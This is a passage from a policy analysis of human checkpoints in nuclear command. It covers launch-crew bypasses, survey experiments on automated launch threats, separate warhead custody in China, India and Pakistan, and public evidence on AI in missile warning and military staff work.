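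Each prime minister also writes a letter for the submarine captains to open if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letters are secret. If a prime minister tells the captain to use his own judgement, that amounts to predelegation.

A submarine force can depend on so many people because its boats are hard to find. If a crew takes another half hour to confirm an order, its missiles will probably survive. But a crew in hiding may also know very little about what is happening, which was part of the problem on B-59.

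### Reasons for a bypass

The best reason to build a launch system that can bypass the crew is to keep the missile force usable after an attack. Without a second way to send launch commands, an enemy could disable the force by destroying its launch centres or cutting their links, even if many missiles survived in their silos. A leader who feared this would be under more pressure to launch on warning. By easing that pressure, a bypass can make the leader's decision safer, even though it weakens the crews' role as a checkpoint.

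Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system of its own, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to react. Submarines weaken their case because they let the United States retaliate without having to react within minutes.

Speed is a poor reason to bypass American crews. The National Park Service says the officers at its launch centre would have finished their work in less than five minutes. Assessing the warning and reaching a decision beforehand takes up more of a missile's flight time. Speed probably mattered more in the early Soviet system, where an order had to pass through several headquarters.

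Governments seldom admit to doubting that launch crews will obey, but the American system allows for disobedience. According to Wiese, the Air Force's screening programme removes people who might launch without an order and people "less likely to turn keys when ordered". The override similarly guards against a crew failing to carry out a launch order.

Preventing unauthorised launch is a good reason for central codes, but it does not justify bypassing the crew, because a missile could require both the code and the crew's consent, as those on American submarines do. Designers who let headquarters fire the missile without the crew have another reason, usually to ensure that it can still be launched after an attack.

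How much losing this check matters depends on how often crews would refuse a mistaken order. That is a question for surveys and experiments, because the design of a launch system cannot show it. Designers may have included an override because they expected refusals, because they expected crews to be dead, or because it was cheap to add. The override may also affect how crews behave. An officer who knows that others can launch without him might decide that refusing is pointless, or might find it easier to refuse because the country's defence doesn't depend on him.

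### Automation as a threat

In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested a different incentive to remove people. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. In the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz argued that handing the launch decision to a computer might work the same way, since fear of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching.

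In a survey experiment, British respondents imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version he decides whether to launch, while in the other an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order.

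The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the two public samples, each respondent answered questions about one version, chosen at random. The members of Parliament (MPs) saw both versions in random order. The table gives the effect of the automated threat compared with the one under Putin's control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
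| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Wording | States who makes the final decision, Putin or a computer | Leaves that sentence out | Leaves that sentence out |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference, about 39% for both |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

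In the first study, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the other threat. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported defying it. The researchers had also predicted that automation would make people feel more threatened by Russia, more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, but they found no significant effect on any of these.

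It is hard to explain why the MPs were more willing to back down from the automated threat when they considered it no more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz speculate that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for the automated system, or may have thought that backing down from it would be easier to justify to voters. Seeing the two versions side by side may also have prompted some MPs to treat them differently, although the researchers cite evidence that this is seldom a serious problem.

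*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a summary for general readers, states that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first study found both effects. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, reports that the public respondents first read a vague warning from Putin that did not mention using nuclear weapons. After that warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use one if NATO defied him. After an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, 56% did, an increase that a leader could get without automating anything.

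The results are moderate evidence that a leader could gain something by automating a launch, at least against an opponent who believed the system was on, and real opponents would have to be persuaded of that. The results do not show that leaders would want to give up control, because the researchers questioned only people on the threatened side. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, has made no public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They do not recommend that any country adopt such a system.

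The experiment also removed the leader's final authority, which is a bigger step than bypassing the crews. It did not test a threat in which Putin keeps the decision but his launch officers can no longer refuse. By the same logic, removing the officers' ability to refuse might make a threat somewhat more believable, and a leader would probably find this much more attractive than giving up the final decision because he would lose no power.

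The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and a threat works only if the other side knows about it. Perimeter is therefore weak evidence that states automate launch systems to threaten their adversaries.

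## Separate storage of warheads in China, India and Pakistan

The American and Soviet systems for bypassing a launch crew depended on missiles that already carried their warheads. China has for decades stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Analysts have long assumed that India does the same, and Pakistan's warheads also appear to be in storage. Under this arrangement, called separate custody, a missile brigade that receives a false order cannot launch a nuclear weapon until others release a warhead, transport it and attach it to the missile, a step called mating.

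### How a warhead reaches a missile

China's procedure is the best documented of the three. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The paper is the latest edition on China in the Nuclear Notebook, a long-running series of arsenal estimates in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has six missile bases and a separate Base 67, which oversees the central warhead stockpile in the Qinling mountains. Each missile base has an "equipment inspection" unit that stores and transports warheads for its brigades. Logistics regiments may carry the warheads to the brigades by rail and road. The warheads are probably attached to the missiles at the base, except at China's new silo fields, where the brigade's own personnel probably attach them.

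These people protect against a mistake mainly because their work takes time, and none of them has to judge whether an attack is real. A permissive action link opens as soon as a code arrives, but a warhead stored separately has to travel to its missile by truck or train. In a country with separate custody, even the 32-minute American false alarm of 3 June 1980 would almost certainly have ended before a convoy reached a missile.

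Base 67, which keeps China's warheads, is only partly independent of the launch brigades. Both belong to the Rocket Force and take their orders from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body. In a report to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026, the Chinese government called its nuclear command process "lean and efficient". Separate custody therefore protects well against a rogue brigade or a hasty decision, but poorly against a leader who acts on a mistaken belief and still holds it the next day.

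Outside analysts have reconstructed six stages of alert: everyday readiness, three classes of preparation, a preparatory order that sets the timing, and a formal order. At Class 1, the last class of preparation, designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only once the formal order arrives from the Commission. If the reconstruction is right, a fully prepared brigade still needs both orders from above before it can launch.

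### Estimates of warheads on missiles

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates each year how many warheads are deployed and how many are stored. The figures below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, and include the United States for comparison.

| | Stockpile, January 2026 | Deployed, January 2025 | Deployed, January 2026 | Stored, January 2026 |
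|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 620 | 24 | 34 | 586 |
| India | 190 | 0 | 12 | 178 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 0 | 170 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 1,770 | 1,930 |

By these figures, China and India each have about 6% of their stockpile deployed, compared with 48% for the United States. Nobody outside the two governments has counted the 34 deployed warheads attributed to China or the 12 attributed to India. The Chinese figure depends partly on US intelligence reports and on what US officials have privately told Kristensen and Korda. The Indian figure is an inference from how India now stores its missiles and sends submarines to sea. Kristensen and Korda attach "considerable uncertainty" to both. Press coverage has been less careful. SIPRI wrote that India and China may now occasionally deploy a few mounted warheads, but The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles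 During Peacetime* (2026) states the deployment as fact in its headline.

SIPRI counts a warhead as "deployed" if it is on a missile or at a base with operational forces, so the term also covers unmated warheads, including some 300 American weapons stored at bomber bases. A Chinese warhead in a bunker beside its brigade could therefore count as deployed and still be held by a custodian.

### Signs of change in China

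Most claims that China is abandoning separate custody come from the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress, the latest of which is *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (Department of Defense, 2025). According to *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026), the 2025 report's nuclear section is shorter than in earlier years because the Pentagon now concentrates on new information. The Pentagon therefore hasn't necessarily withdrawn an older claim that the report omits.

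Kristensen and colleagues warn that American officials seldom publish evidence for such claims and tend to assume the worst case. Past forecasts justify some caution. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. The Notebook and the SIPRI chapter are also not independent of each other, since Kristensen and Korda worked on both.

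China's new silos are the most certain part of the evidence, because anyone can buy satellite pictures of them. China is building 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three northern desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also adding 30 for older liquid-fuel missiles. A solid-fuel missile in a silo can launch quickly, but only if its warhead is already attached, and satellite pictures of a closed silo can't show whether it is.

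It is less certain that the silos contain missiles. The Pentagon wrote in December 2025 that China had "likely loaded" more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies. They saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen in spring 2024, but the covers were too low for loading a missile. They think workers were repairing the silo lids, which American intelligence had reportedly found to be faulty because of corruption.

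No public evidence shows that any missile in China's new silo fields carries a warhead. When Kristensen and colleagues estimate the stockpile from the forces they can see, they reach the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only if they assign up to 160 to the new silos. This suggests that China has produced warheads for the silos, but they could all still be in storage.

The warheads could be stored quite close to the missiles. China has dug underground installations at two places in the Hami field, and it was still tunnelling at Yumen in March 2026. These may be warhead stores, though that is a guess based on their location and the harsh desert climate. If they are, a warhead might have to travel only a few kilometres instead of coming from a central depot, and the brigade's own personnel would probably mate it to the missile. Warheads would formally remain in separate custody, but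 mating them would involve fewer people and take much less time.

According to the Pentagon, China's early-warning satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm it. (The number of satellites is unclear. SIPRI cites the Pentagon for at least three, the Notebook for a likely total of five.) If the missile's flight took half an hour, China's leaders would have about 26 minutes left to take shelter or disperse mobile launchers. Such a system might also support missile defence. But they could not launch on warning with warheads that were still in the mountains, because that option requires keeping at least some missiles armed.

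The Pentagon thinks China wants to be able to launch on warning of an attack, a strategy it calls "early warning counterstrike", translating a Chinese term. It reports exercises in which the Rocket Force receives warning of a nuclear strike and practises launching in response, and "high alert duty" drills in which a battalion stands ready to launch rapidly. The Pentagon has not published evidence for these claims, but a Chinese military newspaper partly supports them. The newspaper described an exercise in November 2021 in which a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The normal response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. The newspaper did not specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional, and it questioned in its headline whether the result counted as a victory.

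The same training programme teaches soldiers each other's jobs so that a unit can keep fighting after losses. The driver of a mobile launcher learns to launch the missile, for example, and a measurement specialist learns to command. This cross-training presumably also makes it easier to replace a soldier who refuses an order.

### Warheads at sea

A submarine on patrol can fire nuclear weapons only if it left port with them aboard. The Pentagon has reported since 2022 that China's six missile submarines conduct "near-continuous" deterrence patrols. Satellite images are consistent with less frequent patrols, with one boat at sea some of the time. On 8 March 2026, all six were visible in port or at a shipyard.

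Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues privately that the patrolling boats carry warheads, but none has said so in public. In July 2025, Chinese state television showed a sailor saying that his unit would fire "without hesitation" if ordered, which is evidence about discipline but doesn't show what was in the launch tubes. The Central Military Commission has historically been reluctant to hand warheads to the armed services, so arming the patrols would be a large step. Western military officials have said privately that their navies already try to track the submarines as if they were fully armed. If so, those navies no longer assume that China keeps its warheads off the submarines.

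Once a warhead is aboard, China needs another way to prevent an unauthorised launch. It could use coded locks or send a custodian with the warhead, as the Soviet navy reportedly did with the torpedo on B-59. Kristensen and colleagues presume that China is improving its controls, but there is no public description of them.

### Reasons to doubt a change of doctrine

Kristensen and colleagues argue that none of this proves China has formally adopted launch on warning. China could instead be preparing to disperse its forces and launch quickly once a crisis began, to keep an enemy from destroying them. For decades it has had liquid-fuel missiles in silos that it planned to arm and launch in a crisis before an attack could destroy them. In November 2025 the government repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The promise doesn't rule out launch on warning, because a government that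 launched after a warning would believe the enemy had already fired.

A better argument against the shift is political. In July 2023 China replaced the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar with officers from the navy and the air force. The defence minister lost his post that October. Leaders who distrust the service this much have a strong reason to keep warheads from it in peacetime, and Kristensen and colleagues consider a handover unlikely under normal circumstances. This argument is an inference about motives, and it holds only until the purge ends, because the leaders will then have commanders they chose themselves.

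Kristensen and Korda, in the SIPRI chapter, write of China's "apparent interest" in launch on warning and say it is developing a missile posture similar to those of Russia and the United States. The Notebook is more cautious about what the silos and drills mean. Both publications conclude that nearly all Chinese warheads remain in storage. The evidence supports moderate confidence that China is building the means to launch on warning, but only weak confidence that it keeps any land-based missile armed from day to day.

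### India's canisters and submarines

India has begun to put missiles in canisters, sealed tubes in which a missile can be stored, carried and launched. A canister protects the missile from dust and damp and saves preparation time. Opening it to install a warhead would lose part of that benefit, so an army that relies on canisters has a reason to install warheads before sealing them. Custodians would then have to hand over each warhead when its missile enters service rather than when a crisis begins.

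This is reason to suspect a change, but it doesn't show that one has happened. A sealed canister looks the same from outside whether or not its missile has a nuclear warhead, and the tube might still allow access to the front of the missile. Kristensen and Korda write only that canisters and submarine patrols suggest India "could be shifting" towards mating some warheads with missiles in peacetime. They assign all 12 of India's deployed warheads to a single submarine and none to missiles in canisters.

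India has three missile submarines. The third, Aridhaman, reportedly entered service in April 2026, and a fourth should follow in 2027. The first boat, Arihant, probably still carries a short-range missile, and the longer-range K-4 that will replace it probably needs more tests after its latest launch in December 2025. The third and fourth boats have eight missile tubes each, twice as many as the first two, so a regular patrol by either would take more warheads out of storage at once. SIPRI assesses that India may have started occasional armed patrols with one boat, but confidence in this should be low.

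### Pakistan's stored arsenal

SIPRI counts no deployed warheads for Pakistan, but counts some for China and India. Pakistan's sea-based weapons are still being developed and tested, so it has not yet had to take warheads out of storage to arm submarines. The count of zero warrants only modest confidence, because Pakistan and India release even less information than China does.

A count of zero deployed warheads may also cover very different arrangements. "De-mated" means only that the warhead is not on the missile. SIPRI defines a stored warhead as one that needs some preparation, such as adding components or loading it on to a launcher. That definition covers both a complete warhead in a distant depot and a warhead stored near its launcher with one part missing. The first might take many hours to get ready and would involve a convoy, while the second might take far less time and involve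 only a few technicians. Outsiders can't tell how strong a checkpoint storage is without knowing how far the warheads are from their launchers, which parts are missing and who holds those parts.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought their most serious conflict in decades. India used aircraft and missiles with conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. According to Kristensen and Korda, both sides took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. Separate storage may have helped, since a strike on a base with no warheads is less likely to look like an attempt to disarm the country, but no public evidence establishes that it did. The strikes could also lead planners to conclude that bases are vulnerable and that warheads should go out to dispersed launchers early in the next crisis.

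### What is wearing the checkpoint away

None of these changes required artificial intelligence. Kristensen and colleagues attribute China's silo programme to several motives, including protection against a first strike, overcoming missile defences, and prestige. Submarines rule out separate custody because the warhead has to go to sea with the missile. Keeping missiles in canisters makes separate custody inconvenient, and leaders who raise readiness choose to give it up for part of the force.

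Keeping warheads on silo missiles is the easiest of these changes to undo. A government can order the warheads back into storage, and it can take a missile that is on alert one week a month off alert entirely. A government that depends on submarines for retaliation would have to end their patrols to return to separate storage.

Kristensen and Korda note that a single missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy missiles in as many as ten silos. A leader who fears such an attack has more reason to launch early. China already has missiles of this kind, India has recently fielded one, and Pakistan is developing one.

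Automated warning could strengthen the case for keeping warheads on missiles. Suppose, with invented figures, that China's satellites would give 26 minutes of warning, and that assessing an alarm, reaching a decision and launching takes 25. Launch on warning would barely be possible, and planners might not think it worth arming missiles for. If software cut the 25 minutes to 15, launch on warning would look practical, and so would keeping missiles armed for it. A force whose warheads are hours away gains nothing from those ten minutes, so separate storage also removes much of the military reason for wanting faster warning.

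### The case against separation

Warheads stored in a few depots are a tempting target. Matthew Bruzzese's study of China's custody units, written for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, finds that the mountain stores are vulnerable to American strikes or disruption, according to The Washington Times (2026). An enemy that destroyed or sealed the stores would not have to find every missile. China has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles and presumably far fewer warhead stores.

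Kristensen and colleagues reply that a nuclear attack is unlikely to come without warning, so China would have time to mate its warheads. They add that no enemy could destroy every launcher hidden in tunnels across China's mountains. But a surviving launcher is useless for nuclear retaliation if its warhead was destroyed in a depot. China's ability to retaliate is secure only if the warheads leave the depots before an attack, so the argument for separate storage depends on leaders ordering the move early enough.

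Moving warheads out of storage is also dangerous. China's stated policy is to raise its alert level under nuclear threat, partly to deter the enemy, and Kristensen and colleagues suggest that loading warheads on to silo missiles could serve as such a signal. But the convoys carrying the warheads could convince the enemy that an attack was coming and that only hours were left to destroy the depots. Perroots later had a similar worry about an American alert in 1983. Warheads on roads and railways are also more exposed to accidents, theft and attack than warheads inside a mountain.

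China's DF-26 missile would make the signals harder to read. It can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and some sources say crews can switch between them even after the missile is on its launcher. China has about 300 DF-26 launchers but perhaps only 100 nuclear warheads for them. Kristensen and colleagues warn that an enemy could mistake preparations for a conventional launch for a nuclear one and strike first.

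A country that keeps its missiles armed doesn't have to rush to collect warheads from depots in a crisis, which other countries could notice. But even in peacetime, it runs the risk that a false alarm leads to a launch. That risk may be worth accepting for a state that fears a surprise attack more than its own mistakes. Submarines can partly solve this problem if they are hard to find, but China's are noisy by American and Russian standards.

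The checkpoint is also strongest when a mistaken launch is least likely. In calm times, stored warheads make launching on a false alarm almost impossible. In a crisis, when leaders are most likely to believe an alarm, the warheads go out to the missiles and the hours of delay disappear. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, ruling out launches on calm-time alarms cut the mean estimated risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia by only half. Storing both countries' warheads apart from their missiles would have about the same effect, because a leader who believed a calm-time alarm would have nothing ready to launch.

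## What official documents show about automating warning and staff work

Countries with armed missiles depend on people who judge alarms within minutes, while a country that keeps its warheads in storage can tolerate a slow warning system. Software could help the people who judge alarms or take over their work. Public documents show the United States adding machine learning to parts of its missile warning and staff work, but reveal very little about the other eight nuclear-armed states. They don't support the broader claim, made in an essay from the Irregular Warfare Center, that all nine are building and deploying AI designed to shorten the time between detection and decision.

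Nuclear states have used rule-based programs in NC3 since the Cold War, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023). These programs apply rules their designers wrote, so they work well when the inputs are of a kind the designers expected. Machine-learning programs instead find patterns in examples. They can handle messier data, but it is often hard to tell why they gave a particular answer.

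### The Pentagon's request for a fusion engine

The most detailed recent document is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The request closed on 24 September 2026. DIU wants software that merges live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor data, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The software should attribute events to particular actors or weapons and attach a confidence score to each alert. It should display new data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two.

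The alerts must support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". As these terms are usually used, an analyst in the loop approves each step, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. In an automated workflow, the alert goes directly to another machine, and DIU asks for data links that would send alerts this way in command and control.

The request doesn't mention nuclear weapons, NC3 or early warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) treats the project as missile defence, for operators who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors. But *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) cites the same project as a sign that the military is exploring AI for nuclear early warning.

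The details support Peck's reading. A few seconds matter greatly to an interceptor crew but very little in a nuclear warning chain, where the conference calls take minutes. DIU also complains that existing tools are poor at telling closely spaced objects apart, which matters more for choosing what to shoot at than for judging whether the country is under attack.

Still, the engine would combine evidence from satellites, radars and intelligence, the three sources that NORAD weighed in Bruce Blair's account. If a prototype succeeds, DIU can also award a production contract without further competition, and other parts of the department could use that contract. A warning centre could therefore adopt the engine later, though no public document shows a plan to do so.

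DIU asks for transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, which could help an officer notice that two alarming reports depend on the same sensor. But it also wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". An analyst assigned to review such patterns could hardly check them and would have little except the confidence score to judge them by.

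Warning systems have given high confidence scores to false alarms. Petrov's computer rated its alert "highest", and the radar report of October 1979 came with "high confidence". The Thule alarm of 1960 gave a 99.9% probability of attack, according to Russian-language news outlet RTVI's summary of an account by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. Such a score generally measures how well a signal matches what the designers expected from a missile, so it can't account for causes they never considered, such as the moon.

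### Software already in missile warning

Sensor analysts probably now work with machine learning. On 23 September 2025 the Space Force accepted a new version of FORGE, the ground system that processes missile-warning data, for a warning squadron at Buckley Space Force Base (Oxford, 2025, *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*). Matt McHugh, an executive at the contractor SciTec, said the new version used "AI/ML throughout the stack" and was dramatically more sensitive, so operators could detect more and stealthier threats sooner.

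The contractor was describing his own product and gave no figure for false alarms. STRATCOM recognised in its 2011 instruction that greater sensitivity tends to bring more false reports. Better software can avoid this, but the gain in sensitivity alone isn't evidence that it did so here. The announcement also doesn't distinguish warning of regional missiles from warning of a nuclear attack on America, though the same satellites supply data for both.

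SciTec says it can now deliver improvements to the working system continuously. Faults should disappear sooner, but officers will have less time to learn what mistakes each version makes. Petrov was sceptical partly because he knew his system's reputation.

According to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi describes current warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting their output.

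In June 2026 Scharre and Depp (2026), analysts who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their example of continuing nuclear work was cybersecurity for NC3. This is an outside judgment, and secret programmes could contradict it, but it fits the thin public record. The people who run American nuclear forces are openly interested in automating parts of the process, partly to gain time, but there is no public sign that STRATCOM or anyone in Washington wants a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself.

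AI could nevertheless enter the nuclear command chain without a programme to put it there. The staff who would advise a president in a nuclear crisis also do ordinary military planning and intelligence work, and they may use the same AI tools for both.

### Planners and advisers

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the conventional American campaign against Iran in 2026, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*. He added that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. Agahi uses a strike on a school in Minab during the same war to illustrate the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence, but Arab News notes that the United States has not disclosed whether AI was used in that strike.

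In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, describes how similar tools might show a president that some nuclear targets no longer matter or are already destroyed. Faster staff work could give planners and lawyers more time to examine an order. But if commanders come to expect an option within seconds, it could also remove the hours in which somebody might have objected.

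The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Rhombus, a company that sells predictions, has won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. In 2023 its software made about 32,000 predictions, 78% of which were accurate. Rhombus says the software helped to calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear escalation. The Air Force contract doesn't establish the magazine's conclusion that such AI is coming to the nuclear arsenal.

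A program with 78% accuracy can still give mostly false warnings when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose an enemy is preparing an attack on one day in a thousand, and the program is right 78% of the time whether or not an attack is coming. About one in 280 of its warnings would be true. This is only an illustration, because Rhombus's figure covers all its predictions. If warning centres still count intelligence as evidence of an attack, as NORAD did in Blair's account, a false prediction could make a faulty sensor more dangerous.

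In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) proposes that the department use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. He would keep people involved in making and carrying out launch decisions. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) worry that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information and speed up escalation. An adviser with too much to read may rely on the AI's summary.

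### Russia, China and Pakistan

Saltini found in 2023 that all five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty saw value in AI for early detection and decision support. All five also endorsed keeping humans in the loop, though it was unclear whether they meant the same thing by that. She found little public information on nuclear AI projects outside the United States.

Su, Wan and colleagues write in the 2025 SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that AI has "not yet been directly associated" with the early-warning efforts that would make launch on warning workable. China's joint theatre command posts are thought to collect and analyse data from its expanding network of radars and satellites, but how much of that work is automated is not public. The report cites Western studies that found broad agreement among Russian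 experts on keeping people central to decisions about nuclear use, though this doesn't show what the Russian military is building.

The pressure to automate may be strongest in South Asia. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a significant incentive to use more AI. No series of human checks would fit into that time. But Pakistan's warheads appear to be in storage, so an answer within 45 seconds would not have helped its leaders much.

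### Which checkpoints the software touches

In the table, a "fusion cell" is a team that merges reports from different sensors, such as the one at NORAD. The effects are inferences from what each tool does.

| Use of AI | Status | Checkpoint | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE missile-warning processing | In service | Sensor analyst | Gives later posts the same processed data |
| Software to reduce false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Sensor analyst | Takes over part of the sorting |
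| DIU's synthesis engine | Proposals closed in September 2026, no stated nuclear role | Fusion cell, perhaps duty officer | Gives several posts the same input, and replaces the analyst in automated mode |
| Prediction software | Under contract, nuclear role not established | Adviser, planner | Gives several people the same expectation |
| Staff tools in the Iran war | In use for conventional operations | Planner | Shortens the time for objections |
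| Language models for studying escalation | Proposed | Adviser | Could give several advisers the same input |
| Cybersecurity for NC3 | Under way | None directly | Protects the links between posts |

None of these documents shows software replacing a whole post in the nuclear chain. None describes AI doing the work of a launch crew or deciding whether to wake the president, which is the duty officer's job.

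The most common effect of automation is that checkpoints share the same input, which makes them more likely to make the same mistake. The three American command centres already share processed satellite data, but radars give them a separate check. A system that merged satellite, radar and intelligence data before anyone looked at them could hide conflicts between the sources, unless officers could still see each one separately.

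### What better fusion would have caught

Past false alarms are a good argument for better software. A program that sorted objects by speed, shape and altitude might have recognised the falling rocket body that a radar reported as a missile in October 1979. It would also have had a good chance of recognising the moon, which caused another false alarm. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 is a harder case, because it was a real rocket. Software could have matched it to Norway's advance notice only if somebody had entered the notice, which never reached the radar crews.

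Agahi suggests that a program could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and look for unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. The comparison might have helped in 1983, when Oko misread a signal in difficult light.

Officers dismissed the computer-generated alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 by checking them against sensor data that bypassed NORAD's computers. A fusion engine connected directly to the sensors could have made the same comparison within seconds. But if everyone received sensor data only through the engine, its faults would be as hard to detect as the faults in NORAD's computers would have been without the data that bypassed them.

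Software should be better at recognising a missile than at recognising an attack. Warning centres can train it on records of thousands of launches and false tracks, but they have no examples of a nuclear attack and only a few of nuclear crises. Su and colleagues describe this shortage as a common concern. Agahi argues that judging whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that the software may lack. Petrov and Perroots both relied on such context.

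### Departing from procedure as a safeguard

Orlando, who teaches at Benedictine College, argued in the journal *Survival* in 2026 that people have prevented disaster by departing from procedure. According to RTVI's summary, he believes that doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable, and that AI performs badly in situations outside the standard procedure. He accepts AI for data analysis, intelligence and making systems more reliable, but not for launch decisions.

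His argument has a sound basis. People write procedures for the causes they can foresee. When an alarm has some other cause, everyone who follows the procedure may make the same mistake, which someone who ignores the procedure might avoid.

His examples are weaker. By his own account, the Thule radar station corrected its report before NORAD told the president, which sounds like ordinary checking. He is also wrong that Petrov did nothing, since Petrov telephoned to report a malfunction. He says the Soviet leadership would almost certainly have ordered a launch if Petrov had reported the alarm, but Podvig's research makes an immediate launch unlikely. A better example is the Pentagon duty officer who departed from procedure in October 1979 by not bringing in more senior officials.

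People also break procedure in dangerous ways. General Grechko had the U-2 shot down over Cuba, and an Iranian operator fired at Flight PS752. A machine that strictly followed the rules would have held fire in both cases. Orlando's argument is therefore strongest for posts where a person who breaks the rules can only slow things down. It is weaker for anyone who can fire a weapon, and it only partly applies to warning analysts, who can break the rules by raising an alarm as well as by doubting one.

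### What the political pledges cover

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi says he "wouldn't call it an agreement", because it consists of the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting. Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that the statement addressed the fear that leaders would hand their judgment to a machine. Shanahan reads it more broadly, as covering both authorising a launch and carrying it out, which would include launch crews. Ford's reading is closer to the wording, which concerns only the decision.

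The United States went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a policy statement quoted by ChinaTalk. It committed to keeping a person involved in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". That wording could cover warning analysts, who inform decisions, and launch crews, who execute them. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment the same year, according to ChinaTalk, and the three countries submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

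Congress has also addressed automation in the annual defence authorisation act. According to Vaddi, the law promotes using machine learning to merge sensor and intelligence data, but requires human safeguards and refers to positive human actions in executing decisions. It therefore protects the human role in carrying out orders more clearly than the human role in assessing warnings.

| Commitment | Decision to use | Carrying out the order | Assessing the warning |
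|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Yes, if "critical" | Yes, if "critical" |
| British and French versions, 2022 | Yes | Similar to the American | Similar to the American |
| Military AI summit blueprint, 2024 | Yes | Not clear | Not clear |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| US defence authorisation act | Yes | Yes | Encourages AI, with safeguards |

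France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States were among the states that endorsed the summit blueprint. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has likewise said that decisions on nuclear use must rest with humans, but his appeal doesn't mention the posts below the leader. A General Assembly resolution could add political weight but would not bind the nuclear states.

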